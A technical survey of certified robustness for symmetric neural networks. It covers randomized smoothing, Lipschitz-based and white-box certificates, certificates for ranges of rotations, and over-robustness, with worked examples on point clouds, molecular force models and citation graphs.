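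Smoothing can certify a wider range of models. 3DVerifier, for example, does not support DGCNN. With smoothing at $\sigma = 0.25$, DGCNN was 79.9% accurate, and its certified accuracy was up to 6.3 percentage points higher than PointNet's.

Computing times are harder to compare. Mu and colleagues report about 128 seconds for the complete PointNet with 1,024 points, on a server processor. If this is the time for one step of the binary search, as it is in their other experiments, ten steps take about 21 minutes per cloud. Smoothing needs thousands of runs of the network, but the runs are independent, so a graphics card can process many at once. Smoothing also needs repeated runs for every prediction, even without a certificate, while a white-box method does not slow prediction.

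### Using symmetry in a white-box certificate

Any white-box region for an exactly invariant model also extends along orbits, and here there is no noise that could break the symmetry.

The width classifier is invariant under shifting both points and under swapping them, so its certified radius of 3.59 applies to the aligned distance. If an attacker moves the points from 0 and 4 to 1,000 and 1,006, the perturbation has a norm of about 1,416, but the best shift reduces it to 1.41. This is below the certified radius, so the prediction is certified. Schuchardt and colleagues similarly note that 3DVerifier's radius of 0.959 for PointNet also applies to the distance after the best pairing of points.

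The group of transformations that a certificate covers doesn't have to preserve distances. Lorenz and colleagues centre every point cloud and scale it to a standard size before it enters the network, so their guarantees extend to copies of the cloud at every position and size.

### Is there a white-box certificate for rotation invariance?

Schuchardt and Günnemann wrote in 2022 that no white-box certificate existed for rotation-invariant models. A year later, Schuchardt and colleagues found none for models with any continuous equivariance. No one appears to have published a verifier for such models by late 2026. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies an equivariant network that predicts the angle of a rotated digit, but it uses random noise. Its best method achieved an average certified radius 1.76 times that of an earlier smoothing method.

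The rotation-invariant classifiers in the 2022 experiments would be hard to verify because they rely on canonical poses. When two of the spreads that determine the pose are nearly equal, a tiny perturbation can turn the pose by a large angle, so any bound on the rest of the network would have to cover many poses.

Lipschitz bounds offer another route. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the output by more than $Ld$. Let $m$ be the margin, the difference between the highest class score and the second highest. If the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant $L$, the difference between any two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}L\|\Delta\|_2$. The prediction therefore stays the same for every perturbation with

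$$\|\Delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Once the network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is known, one run of the network gives both the prediction and its certificate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys ten years of work on networks with a small, known $L$.

If such a network is also invariant, $L$ applies to the aligned distance as well. The network gives the same scores at $X'$ and at every transformed copy of $X'$, so the bound holds for the copy closest to $X$.

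**Permutation.** Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, derived Lipschitz constants for networks that take sets as input. For sets of equal size, they pair the points to minimize the total distance between pairs, and use that total as the distance between the sets. Max-pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under this distance, so the constant of a network like PointNet is no larger than the constant for the layers before pooling times the constant for the layers after it.

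The product also works for the aligned distance used here. Each pooled feature changes by at most the largest change in that feature at any point, and the square of this largest change is at most the sum of the squared changes over all points. Max-pooling therefore has a simple Lipschitz bound, even though it is awkward to handle with linear bounds.

But the product is often much too large. For the width classifier, the linear layer and the final sum each have a constant of $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is 2, while the true constant is $\sqrt{2}$. Since the width is a single number, the radius is the distance to the threshold divided by the constant. The true constant gives $6/\sqrt{2} \approx 4.24$, but the product gives only $6/2 = 3$, which is no better than intervals. In tests on ModelNet40, Nikolentzos and Skianis found that their bounds were close to the observed changes for average-pooling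 but very loose for max-pooling. They did not report certified accuracy.

Some attention-based pooling functions provably have no finite Lipschitz constant. Sorting-based features are much easier to bound. *Quantitative Bounds for Sorting-Based Permutation-Invariant Embeddings* (2025) studies features made by multiplying the point cloud by a fixed matrix and sorting each column of the result. The Lipschitz constant of these features is exactly the largest singular value of the matrix, so a designer can compute it.

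**Rotation.** We can combine these ideas into a deterministic certificate for a rotation-invariant classifier:

1. Subtract the mean of the cloud from every point.
2. Replace each point with its distance from the origin.
3. Sort the distances.
4. Pass the sorted list to a network with a known Lipschitz constant $L$.

The first step removes translation, the second removes rotation and reflection, and the third removes permutation. No step can increase the Frobenius distance between two clouds, so the whole classifier has Lipschitz constant $L$. The usual radius $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$ therefore applies to the aligned distance under all these transformations together.

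This shows that white-box certificates for rotation-invariant models are possible in principle. The classifier would probably be poor, however, because it cannot distinguish shapes whose points lie at the same distances from the centre. Using the distances between all pairs of points instead would preserve the shape up to reflection. The map from points to these distances has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{N}$, or 32 for 1,024 points, and the network would still have to ignore their order.

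*Toward bilipshiz geometric models* (2025) looks for better features that are invariant under permutations, rotations and translations together, and that have a lower Lipschitz bound as well as an upper one. A certificate needs the upper bound, while the lower bound ensures that clearly different shapes get clearly different features. There still seems to be no trained rotation-invariant classifier with a useful certified accuracy from such a bound.

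### Why a CLEVER score is not a certificate

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, state that equivariant image networks have tighter certified robustness bounds. Their argument uses CLEVER, a method that scores robustness by estimating a Lipschitz constant near one input. For a margin $m$, the score is

$$\frac{m}{\max \|\nabla m\|},$$

where the maximum is over all inputs in a small ball and $\nabla m$ is the gradient of the margin. With the exact maximum, or a proven upper bound on it, this would be a valid certificate for any radius within the ball.

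CLEVER only estimates the maximum, by computing the gradient at random points and extrapolating from the largest values. If the network is very steep in one region that fills a millionth of the ball's volume, 10,000 random points have a 99% chance of missing it. The estimated maximum can then be far too low, which makes the score too high, and an attacker who follows the gradient may well find the steep region.

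Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but it uses them to estimate a probability, and a sample of votes gives a valid confidence bound on a probability for any network. Getting such a bound on a maximum from a finite sample requires further assumptions about the network.

Another limitation of Wang and colleagues' theorem is that it doesn't guarantee a higher score than that of an ordinary network, whose gradients might be smaller. They prove only that the gradient has the same size at an input and at every rotated copy of it, provided the transformations preserve norms, so the score is equal everywhere on an orbit.

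Their experiments test attacks, not certificates. On CIFAR-10, a fully equivariant network with ten layers kept 65% accuracy against a strong gradient attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.01. Results were mixed on images that also had blur, noise or other damage. An ordinary network classified 7.3% of these images correctly under attack. Adding a rotation-equivariant branch raised this to 13.6%, but adding a scale-equivariant branch as well lowered it to 3.0%. These accuracies are only upper limits on the networks' true robustness.

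### Certifying a range of transformations

Many networks have no built-in symmetry, and their designers may only want to know that a small rotation, say up to 10°, cannot change the prediction. A certificate for a range of transformations proves this for one input at a time, without assuming that the model is invariant.

A verifier that can use the network's weights first encloses all the transformed copies of the input in a simple region, then bounds the network's output on that region. DeepG, a method for images, finds linear bounds on the transformed input by combining sampling and optimisation. Lorenz and colleagues extended it to point clouds and developed a faster method based on a Taylor approximation.

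As the cloud rotates about the vertical axis, a point at distance 1 from the axis moves along a circle, which the Taylor method replaces with its tangent. For a rotation by $\theta$ radians, the error is at most $\theta^2/2$. Over a range of 60° in either direction, this allows an error of 0.55, which is too large to be useful for a cloud of radius 1. But the verifier can split the range into 60 pieces of 2° each and certify them separately. Each angle is then at most 1° from the middle of its piece, so the error is at most 0.00015.

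With this splitting, both methods certified rotations about the vertical axis of up to 60° in either direction for 95.7% of the correctly classified objects. Plain intervals certified 54.3%. The clouds had only 64 points. For rotations about all three axes, the certified share was 58.7% at a limit of 5°. The obstacle to larger ranges is the number of pieces, since 60° in either direction about three axes would need $60^3 = 216{,}000$.

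*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) refines the first stage by using bounds with several linear pieces, which can follow a curved path more closely than a single line.

Smoothing can also randomise the transformation instead of the coordinates. TSS applies this idea to images, TPC to point clouds, and DeformRS to deformations described by a field of small displacements.

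For a point cloud turning about one axis, the guarantee follows directly from the Gaussian formula. Let $f$ return the class that $g$ predicts most often when the cloud is turned by a random angle with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If an attacker has already turned the cloud by $\theta$, the total angle has mean $\theta$ and the same standard deviation. This is ordinary smoothing in one dimension, so the prediction stays the same whenever

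$$|\theta| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 10°$ and $p = 0.9$, the certificate covers rotations of up to 12.8° in either direction. It needs no splitting, works for any network and does not depend on the number of points. Like other smoothing certificates, it applies to the smoothed classifier and holds only with high probability. For images, the proof must also account for interpolation.

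A range certificate guarantees that $f(XR^T) = y^*$ for every rotation $R$ in the range. All these rotated inputs have an aligned distance of zero from $X$. For an exactly rotation-invariant classifier, the guarantee holds at every angle without any calculation.

The invariance-aware certificates of Schuchardt and Günnemann cover a much larger region around each of these inputs. Suppose someone rotates the scan of a chair by 5° and slightly bends one of its legs. A certificate for rotations of up to 10° does not apply, since no rotation of the original scan gives this shape. An invariance-aware certificate applies if the aligned distance is below the certified radius, even if the rotation is 170° instead of 5°.

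Range certificates work better for deformations such as shearing, which keep an object recognisable but don't leave the classifier exactly invariant. Lorenz and colleagues certified 93.5% of correctly classified objects for shears of up to 0.02 and 70.7% for shears of up to 0.03. A limit on the norm is often too small to cover changes that affect the whole object, because moving each of 1,024 points by only 0.025 gives a perturbation of size 0.8.

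They also suit tasks where full invariance would be a mistake. For example, a classifier that distinguishes a 6 from a 9 should give the same answer after a 10° tilt but not after a half-turn.

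## When a prediction should stay constant: symmetry of the task and of the model

A certificate can prove that a prediction stays constant even when it should change. Suppose a rotation-invariant digit classifier has separate classes for 6 and 9. If it labels an upright 6 correctly, the orbit-based certificate guarantees the label "6" for every rotated copy, including the half-turned one that people read as a 9. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees for that copy is wrong. Schuchardt and Günnemann avoided this problem by merging the two classes. Schuchardt and colleagues later pointed out that the 2022 paper had not discussed whether a constant prediction was desirable.

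### Small changes that alter the true label

Certificates for small perturbations can have the same problem even when no symmetry is involved. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, which change the true label but not the model's answer, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples.

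To make one from an MNIST digit, their algorithm slightly rotates and shifts training images of other classes, finds the resulting image closest to the digit, and changes the digit to look more like that image, within a set limit. They made 100 examples this way for each kind of limit, and one of the researchers altered another 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

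| Limit on the change (pixel values run from 0 to 1) | Automated attack | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (26 on average when successful) | 55% | not reported |
| At most 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| At most 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |

One of the models tested had a certified accuracy of 87% against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples with that limit, it returned the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, its label matched people's 12% of the time.

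This limit is unusually large, since a limit of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey. The experiment therefore doesn't show that inputs with a different true label also exist in much smaller certified regions, like those for point clouds. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 did worse on these images than an undefended network.

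Ideally, the certifier would use a distance that places each input closer to every input of its own class than to any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour search using this distance would label every input correctly.

Later studies found related mismatches with human judgement. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks on CIFAR-10 produce some images that also fool people. A model that changes its answer on such an image counts as fooled, even though the original label may no longer be right. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that leave a model's confident answer unchanged.

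Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images targeted at it, while the majority view of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' low scores are partly a result of the design, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches each choice and so their average has to be 50%. For a fairer comparison, 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. All these models had been trained to resist attacks, but none was certified.

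### Does invariance make a classifier more fragile?

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) gives a simple example of this effect with two images. One has a single white dot (value 1) on a grey background (value 0), and the other has a single black dot (value −1) on the same background. An ordinary fully connected network puts its decision boundary about halfway between the two images, so an attack needs a perturbation with a norm of about 1.

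Now suppose the classifier must be invariant to shifts, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite one. A linear classifier can then use only the sum of the pixels, which is 1 or −1 wherever the dot is. With $d$ pixels, subtracting $1/d$ from each pixel of the white-dot image brings the sum to zero. The norm of this perturbation is

$$\sqrt{d \cdot \frac{1}{d^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}},$$

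or about 0.036 for a 28 × 28 image. Singla and colleagues proved that a simple convolutional network of infinite width learns this linear rule, and a real shift-invariant network was about equally fragile.

The linear rule, rather than the invariance, causes most of this fragility. Another exactly shift-invariant classifier returns "white" if the brightest pixel is further from grey than the darkest one. The smallest successful attack on it lowers the white dot to 0.5 and darkens another pixel to −0.5, which takes a norm of $\sqrt{0.5}$, about 0.71, whatever the size of the image. No shift-invariant classifier can do better on both images, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Invariance necessarily reduces the achievable robustness only where transformations bring inputs of different classes closer together.

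In experiments by Singla and colleagues on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks resisted attacks better than shift-invariant networks of similar accuracy. They also varied the padding of an MNIST network, which raised the share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift from 18% to 98%, and the more invariant versions were less robust. But on synthetic data made of sine and cosine waves, the shift-invariant network was more robust. Attacks on it needed an average norm of 0.25 to 0.33, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for a fully connected network.

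Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, found a similar trade-off for rotations. Training image networks on larger random rotations made them more rotation-invariant but less resistant to attacks that change every pixel slightly, even when the networks were built to be equivariant to quarter-turns. Training against larger attacks made the networks more resistant to them but less rotation-invariant. Gradually increasing the difficulty of both the rotations and the attacks during training gave a better balance.

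They also proved a limit for an artificial task. One feature gives the correct label with probability $p$. Many weak features together allow higher accuracy, but a small attack can reverse them. If a classifier has accuracy $s$ on randomly shifted inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$1 - \frac{(1-p)\,s}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $s = 0.95$, the limit is 59%. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives a related proof for an attacker who hides the one strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. Both proofs use data constructed to have this conflict, so they show only that the conflict can occur.

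In later attack tests by Wang and colleagues, however, equivariant layers improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without any training on attacked images. The results of all these studies depend on the data and the architecture, and they affect only the size of a smoothing certificate, not its validity.

### Three requirements that determine the distance

Schuchardt and colleagues start from the symmetry of the task, not of the model. Let $y(X)$ be the correct answer for an input $X$, and suppose $y$ is equivariant under a group $\mathbb{T}$. Let $d$ be an ordinary distance between inputs, such as the Frobenius distance, which the group's transformations preserve. They look for a new distance $\hat d$ that meets three requirements:

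1. **Transformations don't count.** $\hat d(X, t \circ X') = \hat d(X, X')$ for every $t$ in the group.
2. **Close inputs stay close.** $\hat d(X, X') \le d(X, X')$ for all inputs.
3. **Nothing else is lost.** $\hat d$ is the largest function that meets the other two requirements.

Without the third requirement, a distance that is always zero would qualify. Together, the three leave only one possibility, the aligned distance:

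$$\hat d(X, X') = \min_{t \in \mathbb{T}} d(X, t \circ X').$$

To prove this, take any function that meets the first two requirements. For every $t$,

$$\hat d(X, X') = \hat d(X, t \circ X') \le d(X, t \circ X'),$$

so $\hat d(X, X')$ cannot exceed the minimum over $t$. The minimum itself also meets both requirements. Transforming $X'$ beforehand only changes the order in which the minimum runs through the group, and the identity is one of the transformations it considers. The minimum is therefore the largest such function.

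This does not contradict the result of Tramèr and colleagues, because the aligned distance is an imperfect measure of meaning. It corrects for large changes that a known symmetry makes harmless, but it doesn't detect small changes that alter the true label. Someone still has to choose a sensible limit on the distance for that reason.

### Robustness when the answer should change

For equivariant tasks, a constant prediction can be wrong. Suppose a model predicts a force of $(1, 0)$ on an atom, and we then rotate the molecule anticlockwise by 90 degrees. The force should now be $(0, 1)$. To check the new prediction, we rotate it back and compare it with the original. A prediction of $(0, 1)$ rotates back to $(1, 0)$, so the error is zero. If the model still predicts $(1, 0)$, rotating it back gives $(0, -1)$, and the error is $\sqrt{2}$.

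The check on outputs has to undo the same transformation that was applied to the input. Using the aligned distance for outputs as well would allow any rotation of the forces, so a model that always turned them in the wrong direction would get a perfect score.

In Schuchardt and colleagues' definition, a prediction $f(X)$ is robust for a perturbation budget $b$ and an output tolerance $\delta$ if

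$$d_{\text{out}}\big(f(X),\ t^{-1} \circ f(t \circ X')\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for all } t \in \mathbb{T} \text{ and all } X' \text{ with } d(X, X') \le b.$$

For a classifier, the output distance $d_{\text{out}}$ is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, and $\delta = 0$. With $b = 0$, the definition measures only how far the model is from equivariance around $X$. If the group contains only the identity, the definition reduces to ordinary robustness.

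The group $\mathbb{T}$ belongs to the task, and the model need not have the same symmetry. But if it does, then for every $t$ and $X'$,

$$t^{-1} \circ f(t \circ X') = t^{-1} \circ t \circ f(X') = f(X').$$

If the model has the task's symmetry, the transformation drops out of the condition, which becomes $d_{\text{out}}(f(X), f(X')) \le \delta$. This is ordinary robustness, so an ordinary certificate is enough to prove robustness under the new definition.

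A model with too little symmetry can be robust to every small perturbation of an upright object and still fail when the object is rotated. A model with too much symmetry can fail to distinguish a 6 from a 9, because a half-turn maps one to the other. If the task distinguishes them, its symmetry group must exclude the half-turn. The certifier should then use only the task's group to extend the certified region, even though the model's prediction is constant under a larger group.

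### When smoothing preserves equivariance

Smoothing an equivariant model adds noise to the input and then combines the noisy outputs into one prediction. Schuchardt and colleagues proved that the smoothed model is equivariant if both steps are. The noise must meet the condition already given for invariant classifiers, and transforming all the noisy outputs must transform the combined prediction in the same way.

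| How the outputs are combined | Transformations that preserve the equivariance |
|---|---|
| Majority vote for each label | Reordering the labels, or leaving them unchanged |
| Average | Rotations, shifts, reorderings and all other affine transformations |
| Median of each coordinate | Reordering, shifting or rescaling the coordinates |
| Centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half the outputs | Any that preserve the output distance |

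Taking the median of each coordinate does not commute with rotations. For example, the outputs $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ have median $(0, 0)$. Rotating them by 45° gives approximately $(0.71, 0.71)$, $(-0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0, -1.41)$, whose median is $(0, 0.71)$, but rotating the original median leaves it at $(0, 0)$.

The average avoids this problem, but certifying it requires known bounds on the outputs. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore used center smoothing, the ball method, for molecular forces. Its certificate bounds how far the prediction can move.

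### From edge counts to graph edit distance

Many graph certificates assume a limit on the number of edges an attacker inserts or deletes, with the nodes in a fixed order. If the model and the task have the same symmetry under node renumbering, the limit applies to the graph edit distance, which is the smallest number of edge changes that turns one graph into the other, up to renumbering.

For example, suppose a certificate covers any single edge change to a four-node graph with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. An attacker adds the edge 1–4, which turns this path into a ring, and then renumbers nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 2, 4, 1 and 3. The resulting edges are 2–4, 1–4, 1–3 and 2–3. Compared with the original list, two edges are missing and three are new, for a total of five changes. The adjacency matrix records each undirected edge twice, so ten of its entries change. But undoing the renumbering leaves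 only one new edge, so the edit distance is 1 and the certificate applies. If the model labels individual nodes, the label of the original node 1 must appear at node 2.

The certifier doesn't have to calculate the edit distance, which is NP-hard in general. It only has to prove robustness to edge changes under one numbering of the nodes, because the model's equivariance extends the guarantee to every other numbering.

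Schuchardt and colleagues also generalised existing certificates to unequal costs. If an insertion costs 4 and a deletion costs 1, a budget of 8 allows two insertions, eight deletions, or one insertion and four deletions. Unequal costs are useful when one kind of change is harder for an attacker to make.

Changing even a few edges can change a node's true label. Suppose a research paper cites only two physics papers, and an attacker replaces them with two biology papers. This takes four edge changes, and biology may now be the more likely subject. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, call a model over-robust if its prediction stays the same after the correct label has changed.

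They measured this on synthetic graphs, where the rule that generated the data determines the most likely class of every node. For most nodes, the usual limits on edge changes allowed many graphs in which that class had changed. All the graph networks they tested were over-robust. Using the known labels of neighbouring nodes as well reduced over-robustness without lowering accuracy or ordinary robustness. They also proved that, for a newly added node, a classifier can in principle have optimal accuracy with no adversarial or over-robust examples.

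### Experiments on point clouds, molecules and graphs

Schuchardt and colleagues tested their approach on three tasks and repeated each experiment, including training, with five random seeds. On ModelNet40 point clouds, PointNet and DGCNN were both more than 80% accurate when smoothed with $\sigma = 0.2$, and DGCNN again had the higher certified accuracy.

The second task was to predict the forces on the atoms of eight kinds of molecule. The main model, DimeNet++, had average test errors of 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the certificates guaranteed that its predictions would change on average by at most one thirteenth to one half of these errors. Each certificate held with 99% probability.

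These perturbations are tiny compared with a typical carbon-carbon bond, which is about 150,000 femtometres long. The bounds grew roughly in proportion to the noise, so with 100 times as much noise they would be well above the test errors, although the perturbations would still be only about a thousandth of a bond length. The guarantee therefore suits small numerical errors in a simulation, not an attacker who can visibly move atoms. Schuchardt and colleagues also present it mainly as protection against measurement and simulation errors.

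On this task, SphereNet had lower test errors than SchNet but weaker provable robustness. Its average bounds were more than ten times larger, at 0.35 to 1.61 kcal/mol/Å compared with 0.04 to 0.12.

The third task was to classify the 2,708 research papers in Cora-ML with a graph convolutional network. Counting each inserted edge as 4 units of the perturbation budget instead of 1 greatly increased the certified accuracy for a given budget. Counting deletions more heavily had almost no effect. Schuchardt and colleagues take this as a sign that insertions change predictions more easily than deletions do, which matches the results of earlier attacks.

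Part of the difference, however, comes from the noise, which deleted each existing edge with probability 0.8 and inserted each missing one with probability 0.001. With $p = 0.9$, the Neyman–Pearson argument guarantees a probability of 0.88 after an attacker deletes one edge, but only 0.72 after an attacker inserts one. These bounds are the same for every base classifier with that $p$, so we can't learn anything about the network from the gap between them.

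A certificate without noise gives better evidence. Schuchardt and colleagues used a convex relaxation to certify robustness to changes in the papers' attributes on Citeseer, another citation graph. At a budget of 25, raising the insertion cost from 1 to 4 increased certified accuracy from 6.6% to 23.4%, while raising the deletion cost had no noticeable effect. This pattern did not hold for a classifier of whole protein graphs, which had a certified accuracy of 61.2% when deletions cost four times as much as insertions and 55.6% when the costs were reversed.

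### Unknown symmetries and models without them

The definition requires someone to know the task's symmetry in advance. Data can show that an assumed symmetry is wrong, for example when a 6 rotated by a half-turn matches an image labeled 9, but no finite dataset can prove that a symmetry holds for every input. We can be reasonably safe in assuming that the order of points in a scan doesn't matter, or that forces rotate with a molecule. Whether a photograph keeps its label at every angle of rotation is less clear.

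Some regularities also do not form a group, such as the small tilts that still leave a 6 recognizable as a 6. Schuchardt and colleagues can handle these by restricting the attacker to part of a group. Certificates for a range of transformations cover this case.

Even when the symmetry is known, the most accurate model may not have it. Schuchardt and colleagues mention vision transformers as an example. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml trained ordinary image networks with a penalty for giving different outputs on transformed copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, this reduced error by about 20% relative to earlier training methods, measured under the worst rotation of up to 30° and shift of up to 3 pixels. These networks also did better than ones with built-in symmetry. However,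 the one used on CIFAR-10 had built-in symmetry only for quarter-turns, reflections and shifts, so the comparison doesn't test a model whose symmetry matches the task exactly.

Yang and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, training for the worst transformation does not reduce ordinary accuracy if all transformed copies of an image have the same label distribution. This supports training a network to learn a symmetry that the task has, but a training penalty does not make the network exactly symmetric. The new definition of robustness still applies to such a network, but an ordinary certificate no longer proves robustness under that definition. Schuchardt and colleagues leave certification under their definition to future work for image models that are not exactly equivariant.
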